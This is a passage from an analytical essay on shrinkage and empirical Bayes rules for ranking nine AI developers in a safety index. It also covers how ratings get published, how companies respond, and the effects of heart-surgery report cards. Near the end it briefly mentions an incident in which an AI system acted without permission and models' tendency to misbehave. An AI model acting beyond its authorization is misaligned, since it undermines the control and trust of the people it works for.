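Gu and Koenker replied that the distinction between fixed and random merit matters less than it seems. The merits in Robbins's original problem can be fixed numbers, so the method does not require treating a teacher's ability as a random draw. But this does not answer her complaint, because the rule with the lowest average loss can still misjudge most of the rare −1s in Robbins's group, whether their merits are fixed or random.

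### Two sets of data on mobility

Both sides also compared their methods on real data. Mogstad and colleagues tried to identify the ten commuting zones with the highest mobility among the 100 most populous. Their rule selected the same five zones, including San Francisco, Salt Lake City and Boston, at error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. When they applied Gu and Koenker's rule without a quota, it selected 11, 12 and 14 zones at those rates.

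The second rule can select 11 zones and still meet its 5% limit because its definition of "best" isn't restricted to the top ten. Gu and Koenker count a place as one of the best if its merit is in the top 10% of the estimated distribution, and more than ten places in a particular hundred can meet that standard. A family that wants one of the ten best places needs Mogstad and colleagues' definition. If it just wants a place with high mobility, a cut-off for merit is probably more useful.

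Gu and Koenker pointed out that these data are so precise that the choice of method hardly matters. The estimates run from 0.325 to 0.457, and no standard error exceeds 0.0025. With a quota of 10%, their approach would select the ten highest scores.

They then turned to noisier estimates from families who had moved between areas, which researchers use to separate the effect of a place from the kind of people who live there. Among the 100 most populous commuting zones, their rule selected none for the top ten, even when up to 30% of selections could be false. Under Mogstad and colleagues' method, every zone could rank anywhere from 1 to 100. Both results imply that no one should publish a ranking based on data this poor.

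The two methods differed on the 100 most populous counties. Gu and Koenker's rule selected four counties at a false discovery rate of 30% and two, DuPage and Macomb, at 5%. It never selected Bucks, which had almost the same score as Macomb (0.348 against 0.347) but a larger standard error (0.176 against 0.109). Mogstad and colleagues' method again gave every county a range of ranks from 1 to 100, including DuPage, whose score of 0.540 was far above the rest.

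A family that has to move somewhere would be unwise to rule out DuPage just because its rank is uncertain, since a good bet is more useful to them than no answer. A newspaper that wants to name the ten worst counties, by contrast, can choose not to publish the list, and a mistake would harm any county it wrongly named. Gu and Koenker accept much of this. They write that the stricter rule may be preferable when the stakes are high, as in judging teachers, at the "inevitable cost of reduced power", meaning that it will miss more real differences.

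Mogstad and colleagues mention a compromise, which is to limit the probability that the share of mistakes exceeds a chosen level. A school authority could, for instance, require a 95% chance that no more than one dismissal in 20 is wrong. This would make a list with many wrongful dismissals unlikely, whereas a limit on the average share of mistakes permits such a list occasionally. It would not require every name on the list to be right, so some teachers could still be wrongly dismissed.

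## Do these rules work for nine AI developers?

Compound-decision rules add little to a ranking of nine AI developers. The top four companies in the AI Safety Index keep the positions they have in the published scores. Below them, the order depends on guesses about how large the errors are and which companies belong in the same group.

### What the rules assume

Gu and Koenker's rules start from a single score for each company, so they can't correct for the choice of weights, such as how much current harms should count. They can correct for noise, for example by estimating how much of Meta's lead over Alibaba Cloud is due to it.

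Applying a rule to each domain before averaging would make this worse. Shrinkage would pull companies' scores closest together in the domains with the noisiest grades. This would in effect lower those domains' weights, because they would contribute less to the differences between companies' averages.

The rules also need a standard error for each score. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate one. The institute could, but not very accurately. If four reviewers grade a domain, the standard deviation estimated from their grades is typically off by about 40%.

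Most versions of the rules also assume that the errors follow a bell curve and are independent between companies. Mistral's errors can't follow a bell curve, because reviewers can't give it less than an F. The companies share a panel, so a change in one reviewer's standards can move many scores at once.

Shrinkage towards a common mean can reorder companies only if some scores are noisier than others. If all nine scores had an error of 0.20, Anthropic's would fall from 2.66 to 2.58 and Mistral's would rise from 0.33 to 0.38, but the ranking would stay the same.

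Nine companies are also too few to estimate how merit varies across the group. The published scores have a standard deviation of 0.85, but if they came from a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from 0.57 to 1.62. The shape of the distribution would be even harder to estimate. Even in Robbins's problem, where only the share of +1s is unknown, the estimate from a group of nine would have a standard error of about 17 percentage points. Rules for selecting the best few members, such as the top 10%, have a simpler problem, because 10% of nine companies is less than one company.

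### Shrinking the Summer 2026 scores

Suppose the standard error is 0.15 for the scores of the five companies that answered the institute's survey and 0.40 for the scores of the four that did not. Both figures are invented, but reviewers are probably less accurate about companies that tell them less.

Standard shrinkage pulls all nine scores towards their common mean:

1. The nine scores have a mean of 1.274 and a variance of 0.7153.
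2. Some of that variance is error. The average squared error is (5 × 0.15² + 4 × 0.40²)/9, or 0.0836, which leaves 0.6317 as the estimated variance of latent merit.
3. A company that answered the survey keeps 0.6317/(0.6317 + 0.15²), or 97%, of its distance from the mean. A company that did not answer keeps 0.6317/(0.6317 + 0.40²), or 80%.
4. Z.ai is 0.394 below the mean and keeps 0.381 of that, so its estimate is 0.89. Alibaba Cloud is 0.404 below and keeps only 0.323, so its estimate is 0.95.

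Alibaba Cloud therefore overtakes Z.ai, although there is no new evidence in its favor. A low-scoring company's estimate rises more when its score is less reliable, so a company that expects a low score would benefit from not answering the survey. Not answering would lower the estimate of a company with good practices. For example, if Google DeepMind's error rose to 0.40 and nothing else changed, its estimate would fall from 1.98 to 1.86.

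The common mean may be a poor target for shrinking the silent companies' scores, because those companies average 0.58 and the others average 1.83. An alternative is to shrink each score towards the mean of its own group.

Among the companies that answered, the variance is 0.522, of which 0.0225 is error. The rule keeps about 96% of each score's distance from 1.83, which puts Z.ai at 0.92. The other four scores have a variance of only 0.055, less than the 0.16 that error alone should produce. Subtracting 0.16 from 0.055 gives an estimated variance of merit of −0.105. A variance can't be negative, so the usual practice is to set it to zero. The rule then treats every difference among the four as noise and gives each company 0.58.

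| Company | Assumed error | Published score | Shrunk to the mean of all nine | Shrunk to its own group's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.15 | 2.66 | 2.61 | 2.62 |
| OpenAI | 0.15 | 2.28 | 2.25 | 2.26 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.15 | 2.01 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 0.15 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Z.ai | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| xAI | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
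| DeepSeek | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Mistral | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Z.ai goes from 0.06 behind Alibaba Cloud to 0.34 ahead of it, with the same scores and assumed errors. The first result assumes that the common mean is the right target. Even then, there is only a 56% chance that Alibaba Cloud is really better than Z.ai, so a rule that requires 80% certainty would tie them.

The results also depend on the invented figures. If the error for the companies that answered stays at 0.15, Alibaba Cloud passes Z.ai in the first calculation once the error for the silent companies exceeds about 0.20. In the second calculation, the four silent companies become identical once that error exceeds about 0.23.

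Identical estimates are weak evidence that the four companies are equally safe. With an error of 0.40, scores at least this close together would occur about 20% of the time if the companies' merits were the same, and about 12% of the time if their merits had a standard deviation of 0.3.

### When precision predicts merit

*Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2022) is about the choice between a common mean and a group mean. When merit is related to precision, standard methods shrink noisy scores towards the wrong target.

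Chen's main example is the Opportunity Atlas, which estimates how children from poorer families in each American neighbourhood fare as adults. One of its measures is the chance that a Black child from a fairly poor family will reach the top fifth of incomes. Neighbourhoods with few such children have noisier estimates, but they also tend to be wealthier and to offer better prospects, so a common mean is too low for them. Among AI developers the link seems to be reversed. The companies that disclose least have the lowest scores, so a common mean is probably too high for them.

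Chen's method, called CLOSE, has three steps:

1. Estimate how the mean and the spread of merit change with the standard error. The mean *m*(σ) is the average score of members whose standard error is near σ. The variance *v*(σ) is the variance of their scores around that average, minus σ².
2. Subtract *m*(σ) from each score and divide by the square root of *v*(σ). This puts all members on one scale, on which merit should no longer depend on precision. Then estimate the distribution of merit on that scale by nonparametric maximum likelihood.
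3. Use that distribution to estimate each member's merit, and convert the result back to the original scale.

If merit follows a bell curve at each level of precision, the estimate for a score *y* is

*m*(σ) + [*v*(σ)/(*v*(σ) + σ²)](*y* − *m*(σ)).

This is ordinary shrinkage with a target and a spread that depend on σ. The last column of the table uses this formula with only two values of σ.

Chen tested the method on simulated data resembling 15 measures in the Opportunity Atlas and calculated how much of the possible improvement over raw scores each method achieved. 100% was the improvement that a statistician who knew the true distribution would achieve.

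| Method | Median without other neighbourhood data | Median with other neighbourhood data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard shrinkage | 30% | 70% |
| One common distribution, estimated without assuming its shape | 51% | 80% |
| CLOSE, assuming a bell curve | 86% | 93% |
| CLOSE, without assuming a bell curve | 87% | 95% |

Most of the gain came from letting the shrinkage target and the spread vary with precision. Dropping the assumption of a bell curve added only one or two points. Without the other data, standard shrinkage did worse than the raw scores on several measures.

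A second test imitated the Seattle programme that helped families move to better neighbourhoods. Chen selected the top third of neighbourhoods in each of 20 large areas, using one noisy version of the scores to choose and another to check the choice. On the median measure, CLOSE improved on standard shrinkage by 3.2 times as much as standard shrinkage improved on raw scores. For some measures with a strong link between precision and merit, selecting by standard shrinkage gave worse neighbourhoods than selecting by raw scores. But on the measure that the Seattle programme used, the link was mild and CLOSE did very slightly worse than standard shrinkage.

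The evidence for the method is therefore good, but it comes from data on a very different scale. To use CLOSE on AI developers, a rater would need a standard error for each company and enough companies at each level of precision to estimate both a mean and a spread. With nine different standard errors, the first step would fit two curves to nine points. In the example above, the second step would fail for the silent companies because it divides by their estimated spread, which is zero. Chen's software substitutes a small positive number, which avoids the error but adds no information about how much those companies differ.

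The method's mathematical guarantees don't help much here either. The main theorem formally applies to groups as small as seven, but Chen warns that its constants are probably large and that it is useful for showing how quickly the extra error falls as the group grows. Under the weakest smoothness condition the theorem allows, and ignoring logarithmic terms, the bound is 100 times smaller for a group of 9,000 than for a group of nine.

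Whether CLOSE is appropriate also depends on why evidence is missing. Adusumilli, Gu and Tao (2026), in *Empirical Bayes for Compound Adaptive Experiments*, study experiments that stop when the results so far meet some condition, as tests of website changes often do. The amount of data then depends on the results, but it gives no information about merit beyond what is in the results. They find that CLOSE then uses the same data twice and shrinks too little. Estimating one common distribution remains valid, even if the statistician doesn't know the stopping rule.

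Both situations could arise when people rate AI developers. If weak companies avoid the survey because they are weak, not responding is evidence of weakness, and the group mean is the better target. But if researchers stop looking once they have found enough to fail a company, having little evidence on that company gives no information beyond its bad score, and the common mean is the better target. The Future of Life Institute says it applied the same search protocols to every company, so the first explanation is more likely for its index. Some companies may still have ignored the survey for reasons unrelated to safety.

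### Which companies belong in the same group?

Gu and Koenker treat the members of a group as exchangeable, meaning that someone who had not seen the scores would have no reason to expect any particular member to be better than another. Exchangeable members can still differ a great deal.

That is hard to believe of these nine companies. They work under different laws, and the Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers guides to the rules in China, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois. The guides help reviewers interpret the evidence but don't set grading thresholds or adjust scores. The companies' businesses also differ. Mistral, for example, has less control over how people use its open models than a company that keeps its models on its own servers.

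A rater could respond by grouping companies by home country. If Google DeepMind counts as American, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones average 0.74. With the same assumed errors as before, xAI's estimate rises from 0.65 to 0.89 because it now shares a group with Anthropic and OpenAI. The differences among the Chinese companies are smaller than error alone should produce, so all three get 0.74. xAI moves from seventh place to fifth, although there is no new evidence about it. Mistral, the only European company, has no others in its group.

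| Group used for shrinkage | Company in fifth place |
|---|---|
| All nine companies | Alibaba Cloud |
| Companies that did or did not answer the survey | Z.ai |
| Companies with the same home country | xAI |

The published scores barely support grouping companies by country. The Future of Life Institute notes that the three companies with failing grades come from the United States, China and Europe, and xAI scores below two of its three Chinese rivals. Grouping by survey response is easier to defend, because a company's willingness to answer questions is somewhat related to its safety practices. But a rater who chose the grouping after seeing the scores could put any of three companies in fifth place.

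Even the choice of which developers to include can change their order, without any change in the developers themselves. If a rater left out the three leaders and shrank the other six scores towards their own mean of 0.75, Z.ai would be back ahead of Alibaba Cloud, by 0.79 to 0.76. Meta's estimate would drop from 1.32 to 0.93, because the remaining scores vary only slightly more than their assumed errors alone would produce.

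The top four stay in the same order under all these groupings. They answered the survey, so the example gives them precise scores, and shrinkage barely moves precise scores unless the developers in a group hardly differ. The rules therefore confirm the part of the published order that was already clearest, but disagree with one another about developers for which the evidence is poor.

Information about each company could in principle replace crude groups. Chen's model allows the mean and spread to depend on other characteristics as well as precision, but each added characteristic makes the mean and spread harder to estimate. With nine companies, grouping by law, business model and survey response would produce several groups containing only one company.

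### Could past editions supply a prior?

A rater might use a company's score from an earlier edition as the starting point for its new score. This would avoid judging xAI by Anthropic's conduct. But earlier editions measure roughly the same companies, so they add little information about how merit is distributed among AI developers.

Using old scores is also risky when conduct changes. xAI scored 1.17 in December 2025, when it answered the survey, and 0.65 in July 2026, when it did not. If the errors are 0.15 and 0.40 and its merit stayed the same, the best estimate weights each score by the inverse of its squared error:

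(1.17/0.15² + 0.65/0.40²)/(1/0.15² + 1/0.40²) = 1.11.

That would put xAI ahead of Z.ai and back in fifth place. The calculation can allow for real change in merit between editions by adding the variance of that change to the error variance of the old score. If merit typically changes by 0.3 between editions, xAI's estimate falls to 0.96, still ahead of Z.ai under the same method. But using old scores this way means that a company whose practices had got worse could stop answering questions and benefit from its old score for at least one more edition.

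Most reviewers also stay on the panel from one edition to the next. If one of them has always been too generous to a company, combining the company's scores from two editions counts the same mistake twice, but the formula treats the scores as independent.

Gu and Koenker's work on dialysis centres also suggests caution. They found that a centre's mortality in one year was only weakly correlated with its mortality in the next, and the correlation was negative about as often as it was positive. They treated a centre's quality as fixed for three years at a time but were reluctant to assume it was stable for longer. AI developers have replaced whole safety policies in less than three years.

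### Do fully Bayesian methods help?

Empirical Bayes methods treat the estimated distribution of merit as exact, which is why the example above led to the absurd claim that the four silent companies are certainly identical. A fully Bayesian method starts with a range of plausible distributions, uses the scores to revise the probability of each, and averages over all of them.

Ignatiadis and Kankanala (2026), in *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics*, develop such methods, including a Bayesian version of Chen's model. They prove that, for scores of equal precision, the usual nonparametric maximum likelihood method is inadmissible, meaning that a better rule exists. For the neighbourhoods Chen studied, their fully Bayesian estimates were close to the empirical Bayes ones, but the Bayesian analysis showed much more uncertainty about which neighbourhoods were better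 than others.

For example, suppose a rater thinks the four silent companies are equally likely to have identical merits or merits with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the error is 0.40, the published scores favour identical merits by odds of only 1.6 to 1, which raises the probability of identical merits from 50% to 62%. Averaging over both possibilities restores the published order, with tiny gaps between the estimates: 0.62 for Alibaba Cloud, 0.59 for xAI, 0.56 for DeepSeek and 0.55 for Mistral.

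A rater who started out 90% sure that the companies differed would still be 85% sure after seeing the scores, and would put Alibaba Cloud at 0.67 and Mistral at 0.50. Neither rater's opinion changes much. With so few companies, the prior comes mostly from the rater's own opinion, and empirical Bayes methods were meant to avoid that.

Ignatiadis and Kankanala recommend fully Bayesian methods particularly for groups of moderate size, but their examples are 68 policies, 75 nurse practitioners and 108 companies, so ranking nine developers is a different problem. The main benefit of these methods for AI ratings would be a more truthful account of uncertainty, because a rater could report the probability that each pair of developers is in the right order under several reasonable priors. If the answer for a pair changed with the prior, readers would know that the scores were not enough to determine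 the order.

### Is it fair to judge one company by the others?

A rule that works well on average can still give a bad result for a particular company. If a buyer requires at least a C, which is worth 2.0, Google DeepMind's published score of 2.01 passes. Shrinking that score towards the mean of all nine developers' scores gives 1.98, which fails only because most other developers did worse.

Chen and colleagues set out the logic behind this. If most members of a group fall short of a standard, a member that appears to meet it narrowly has probably been lucky, so the buyer should demand a higher score. For a standard *k*, a group mean *m* and a variance of merit *t*², the score a company needs is

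*k* + (*s*²/*t*²)(*k* − *m*),

where *s* is the company's standard error. In the example, a company that answered the survey needs 2.03 and a silent one needs 2.18. This is sensible for a buyer who makes many such choices and cares about the overall result. Google DeepMind could reasonably reply that Mistral's grades are no evidence about its own testing.

The usual defence of shrinkage is that ranking by raw score has a larger average error. Raw-score ranking uses only each company's own results, but it doesn't correct for luck, and it gives a badly documented company's score as much weight as a well documented one's. Someone who objects to an error caused by shrinkage should object at least as much to a larger error caused by chance.

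If the common mean and spread in the example were correct, shrinkage would be more accurate than raw scores for nearly every individual silent company, as well as for the group, which strengthens this defence. A silent company's shrunken score would have a smaller expected squared error than its raw score whenever its true merit was between 0.08 and 2.47, so only an exceptionally good or bad company would be worse off.

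Shrinking towards the group mean leaves much less room for error. It gives every silent company 0.58, which is more accurate than the raw score only if the company's true merit is between 0.18 and 0.98. A company with a true merit of 1.5 that ignored the survey because its staff were busy would score 0.58 whatever the reviewers wrote. Kline and colleagues' report card had a similar effect on Disney.

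The claim that raw ranking has a larger average error than these rules also needs evidence in each case. It was false in some of Chen's tests, and even where it is true, the rules may reduce the error only slightly, as they did for the dialysis centres. Nobody has shown that any of them would reduce the average error for nine AI developers.

A company can ask a rater to correct a misreading of its policy, but it can do nothing about an estimate that is too low because of its rivals' scores or a statistician's choice of group. This is a good reason not to use shrinkage in decisions that punish a named company. It is a weaker objection to using shrinkage privately, for example to decide which developers an inspector should visit first.

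Neither rule gives a good reason to rank Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in a particular order. With the assumed errors, the raw scores imply a 51% chance that Z.ai is better, while shrinkage towards the common mean implies a 56% chance that Alibaba Cloud is. A rater can leave the pair unranked instead of choosing between the rules, which avoids wrongly placing either developer above the other.

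## How should a safety rating be published, and what does a rank do to behaviour?

Whether a rater should rank Z.ai above Alibaba Cloud or leave the two unranked depends partly on the rating's purpose. The Future of Life Institute wants to make safety practices "visible and comparable" and so create "reputational pressure", because competition may otherwise reward companies for putting profits before safety. A numbered list probably creates more pressure than a diagram that leaves some pairs of companies unranked. But companies under pressure may raise their scores without becoming safer, and a list that exaggerates small differences can embarrass a company that doesn't deserve it.

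### The case for a single order

Anyone can understand that a company came last, and journalists can report it in a headline. The Future of Life Institute lists *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and *Nature* among the outlets that covered its December 2025 edition. The institute says its president, Max Tegmark, speaks of driving a "race to the top" among AI companies. That kind of competition requires each company to know who is ahead of it, which a ranking shows.

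A published ranking may also help employees who already want their company to be more open. Bommasani and colleagues expect their transparency index to do this and to set concrete targets. They cite a 2022 study in which Kogen examined a ranking of 26 technology companies on privacy and free expression. Kogen read the ranking's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced the companies.

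Some readers also have to choose a supplier even if the evidence is weak. For a hospital that needs one chatbot supplier and has no view on the weights, the rater's order is a reasonable default. Without it, the hospital might decide between two similar suppliers by price alone. A wrong choice between near-equals does the hospital little harm, so the need to choose is a good argument for giving buyers a best guess. It is a weaker argument for telling the public that a particular company is the worst, because a mistake could do that company real harm.

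### When small gaps become headlines

Mistral "scored dead last on safety", according to the key findings of the Future of Life Institute's summer report. It trailed DeepSeek by 0.14 points. If four reviewers graded each domain, raising five of Mistral's 24 grades from an F to a D- would have closed that gap. If each score has a standard error of 0.15, the raw scores imply about a 25% chance that Mistral is actually better than DeepSeek. If the standard error is 0.40, which is possible because neither company answered the survey, the chance is about 40%.

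No company has a lower letter grade than Mistral in any domain, so the choice of weights is not the problem here. The institute could have written that Mistral was among the lowest-scoring companies and that the evidence did not clearly separate it from DeepSeek.

The institute has also reported a change in rank in a headline, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). OpenAI led by 0.34 points in that edition, less than the 0.42 needed for a clear difference if each score has an error of 0.15, so the gap was weak evidence for the headline at the time. OpenAI had also answered the survey, while Google DeepMind had not (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The headline may well have been right, since OpenAI has stayed ahead in both later editions even though Google DeepMind now answers the survey too.

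Ranks also hide how good or bad the companies are. Meta came first in the original transparency index with 54 points out of 100, and Fortune (2023) summed up the results as "everyone failed". Letter grades avoid this problem, though they can lead to harsher headlines, such as Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*.

### How AI companies have responded

Three of seven companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the July 2025 edition, and five of eight answered for the December 2025 edition. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta was the only American company that did not answer in December. Tegmark told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and contrasted the latest response with the lack of interest at the start. But the number of companies answering had not risen since December, because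 xAI stopped answering when Meta started.

Companies earn credit in the index for answering the survey, so their participation shows that they respond to the rating in a way that takes little effort, but not that they changed how they build or test models.

The transparency index offers better evidence. For the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues asked 19 companies to report on their own practices, and 14 did. On average, these companies released new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. AI21 Labs published the first model card for Jurassic-2 and scored 50 points higher than in 2023 for the same model. OpenAI, also scored on the same model in both years, gained one point.

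The index almost certainly prompted many of these disclosures, because companies made them in reports written for it. It is less clear that the earlier ranking did. If it had, the eight companies in the 2023 edition should have done much better than the six newcomers, but they scored only about one point more on average. This comparison is rough, because developers of open models tend to score higher, and they made up three of the six newcomers but only three of the other eight. Still, being asked direct questions probably mattered more than having ranked badly. Some companies also said they took part because customers had asked about transparency.

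In a similar comparison, which Bommasani and colleagues also cite, public criticism seems to have mattered more. Researchers found in 2018 that three companies' face recognition systems were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, those three had reduced the differences considerably, while two companies not in the first audit had differences about as large as the original ones.

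Much of the progress on transparency did not last. The average score fell from 58 to 41 in 2025, but the test had also become harder. Participation is a cleaner measure because it does not depend on how companies are scored, and it fell from 14 of 19 companies to seven of 23. All seven had also written reports in 2024, so the index lost half of its earlier participants, including Anthropic and Mistral. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was late with documents on Gemini 2.5.

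Wan and colleagues note that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the 2025 index, and suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low place but have little to gain from a high one. If so, a ranking mainly puts pressure on companies near the bottom. That pressure doesn't always work, since xAI and Mistral are near the bottom of both this index and the AI Safety Index.

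Companies also tend to do the easiest things first. In the 2024 transparency index, 12 of 14 companies described their models' risks and eight demonstrated some of those risks. Only five published evaluations of unintentional harm, and four of intentional harm. Each company chose which of its models to submit for scoring, so it could have picked the one it had documented best.

The Future of Life Institute found a similar pattern in whistleblowing policies. The published policies offer several ways to report a danger, but even the leading companies score at or near zero on parts of the follow-up, such as investigation standards. The institute tells companies how to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". Its list includes hard tasks, such as building a substantial safety team at xAI, but a company that mainly wants a better grade will presumably start with the paperwork.

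The rating has not stopped companies from retreating on important commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. None of them lost a place in the next edition of the index, and Meta rose. Ranks only compare companies with each other, so they can't show a retreat that all the leaders make together. Grades also rose in the safety frameworks domain, which covers those pledges, from C+ to B- for Anthropic and from D+ to C- for Meta. Reviewers may have thought that improvements elsewhere in the frameworks outweighed the weaker pledges.

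The companies have publicly given the index little credit. When The American Bazaar collected replies to the December edition, OpenAI said it shares its safety research to help advance industry standards, Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety as its models advance, and xAI sent what seemed to be an automated message, "Legacy media lies". Tegmark did tell Kulp that Google had become more open about its whistleblower policy. New laws may explain some of the other improvements, since the institute notes that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

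### Report cards for heart surgeons

Medicine has stronger evidence on what public ratings do. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors usually know more about a patient than the records show. A surgeon could therefore improve a score by turning down patients who were sicker than their records suggested.

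Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared changes in these two states with changes in the rest of the country between 1987 and 1994. They followed about 1.8 million elderly people who had had a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. Turning away the sickest patients could improve surgeons' results, but by itself it would not improve the results for this whole group, which includes the patients turned away.

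In the table, "sicker" patients are those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack. The ranges come from different assumptions about when the New York report cards took effect.

| Measure | Change due to report cards | Usual level |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients' hospital spending in the year before surgery, a sign of how ill they were | Down 4% to 5% | – |
| Heart attack patients who had bypass surgery within a year | Up 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points | 13.1% |
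| Sicker patients who had angioplasty, an alternative to bypass, within a year | Down 1.5 to 1.7 points | 8.8% |
| Sicker patients who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year | Up about 2 points | 9.4% |
| Sicker patients who returned with another heart attack within a year | Up about half a point | 5.5% |

Surgeons did more operations, but the increase was entirely among healthier patients, who gained little from it. Mortality among sicker patients rose by 0.8 percentage points under one assumption and did not change significantly under the other. The one clear benefit was that teaching hospitals took on more of the severely ill. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

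Among bypass surgery patients alone, deaths within a year appeared to fall by about one percentage point. The policy would have looked like a success to anyone judging it by the kind of figure printed on the report cards.

Doctors' accounts support this explanation. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Random error may have given surgeons more reason to avoid risky patients, because a few unlucky deaths could put a surgeon at the bottom of the table, which would hurt the surgeon's reputation more than an equally lucky year would help it.

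The study covers at most the first four years of the report cards, and Dranove and colleagues think the long-run benefits could be large. It also assumes that nothing else changed differently in the two states. When they used only three neighbouring states for comparison, the harm to sicker patients remained, but the rise in hospital spending was no longer statistically significant.

How much patients used the ratings is also uncertain. Physicians Practice reports that few people consult report cards, and that New York's top-rated heart programmes did not gain market share despite their lower death rates. An earlier study cited by Dranove and colleagues found that highly rated hospitals and doctors did gain market share. Publicity seems to matter whether or not patients use the ratings, because Healthcare Economist (2012) describes two studies in which both better care and patient selection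 appeared when the results were public.

An AI developer could do something similar by avoiding difficult tests. A company that looks harder for dangerous behaviour in its models will probably find more of it, and a rater who marks down alarming results gives the company a reason to stop looking. The AI Safety Index's reviewers instead gave Alibaba Cloud credit for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave and for dealing properly with an incident in which an AI system acted without permission.

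### Five ways to publish a rating

| Format | What it claims | What data it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered ranks | Each company is better than the next one down | One overall score per company | Tiny gaps look the same as large ones |
| Scores with intervals | Each company's true score probably lies within its range | Overall scores and their standard errors | Readers may treat every overlap as a tie |
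| Tiers | Companies in a higher tier are better than those in a lower one | Scores, standard errors and a rule for how certain an order must be | Companies on either side of a boundary look further apart than they are |
| Partial-order diagram | A company above another on a connecting line is at least as good in every domain | Unrounded domain scores, preferably with standard errors | Readers may take height for rank, or a missing line for a tie |
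| Tool with adjustable weights | This is the order for someone with these priorities | Domain scores for every company | Readers may keep changing the weights until their favourite wins |

Scores with intervals keep the most information, but the usual 95% intervals can overlap even when two scores clearly differ. If each score in the AI Safety Index had a standard error of 0.20, these intervals would run from 1.62 to 2.40 for Google DeepMind and from 0.93 to 1.71 for Meta. They would overlap, although the gap of 0.69 between the two scores is larger than the 0.55 needed for a clear difference. If both scores are equally precise, bars of about 1.4 standard errors on each side would solve this, because two such bars just touch when the gap reaches the threshold.

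Tiers are easier to report. If companies mainly want to avoid the bottom, a tier can put nearly as much pressure on them as a rank, without singling out Mistral over a gap of 0.14. The index's letter grades look like tiers, but they use fixed cut-offs set without accounting for error. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03 between December and July, yet its grade dropped from C+ to C. Even when a rater forms tiers from the evidence, some companies will be near a boundary, so the rater should print the scores beside the tiers to show which ones.

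A partial-order diagram suits readers who disagree about priorities, because it shows which comparisons hold regardless of those priorities. But it doesn't show how large a lead is. Random error can also hide a real difference, because if it pushes a company's score below its rival's in even one domain, the diagram no longer ranks that company above the rival.

A tool with adjustable weights is the most useful format for buyers. A hospital could give more weight to current harms, the domain that includes user privacy, and see whether its preferred supplier still ranked first. Companies could abuse the tool by advertising whichever weights ranked them highest, so it should show what share of the possible weightings produces each ranking. It should also show the error in the scores, because choosing weights precisely does not make the scores more accurate.

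For a general audience, tiers with scores and intervals seem the best compromise. The diagram and the tool can go on the rater's website for people who want to examine the ordering or decide what to buy. Before publishing, the rater could show the main format to a few hundred people and ask whether it proves that DeepSeek is safer than Mistral. If most of them say yes, the format needs more work.

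### Data that would let outsiders check a ranking

The Future of Life Institute already publishes its evidence and the companies' survey answers. Five additions would let outsiders check most of the calculations:

- **Anonymised reviewer grades** would show how much the reviewers disagree, and therefore how large the random error is.
- **Unrounded domain scores**, only 54 numbers for nine companies and six domains, would show which companies really dominate others.
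- **The number of reviewers per domain** would show which averages rest on only a few opinions.
- **A code for missing evidence** would separate a safeguard that a company is known to lack from one that it has not disclosed.
- **Results under other weights** would show which places depend on counting the six domains equally.

Only the first of these poses much risk to confidentiality. The seven reviewers are volunteers, and their names and specialities are public. If two of them graded a domain, readers might guess who gave which grade, and a company could put pressure on the harsher grader. Some experts might then refuse to take part, or give gentler grades to powerful companies.

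Publishing only an average and a measure of spread does not always hide reviewers' individual grades. If two reviewers' grades average 2.15 and differ by 0.3, one must have given a C and the other a C+. Giving each reviewer the same label in every domain would be riskier still for reviewers, although outsiders would need those labels to find out whether a reviewer consistently favours a company.

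The institute could avoid most of this by pooling the nine companies. For each domain, it would publish a single figure for how far reviewers' grades typically fall from a company's average. Nobody could work out an individual grade from that figure. With four reviewers per domain, it would also be more accurate than a separate estimate for each company, with a typical error of about 14% instead of 40%. Publishing separate figures for companies that answered the survey and those that did not would show whether scores based on less evidence are noisier, but would raise the error to about 20%.

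Pooling would still hide favouritism. To check for it, the institute could give the full grades to an independent statistician, who would keep them confidential and publish only the conclusions. Readers would have to trust the statistician, but they now have to trust the institute without an outside check.
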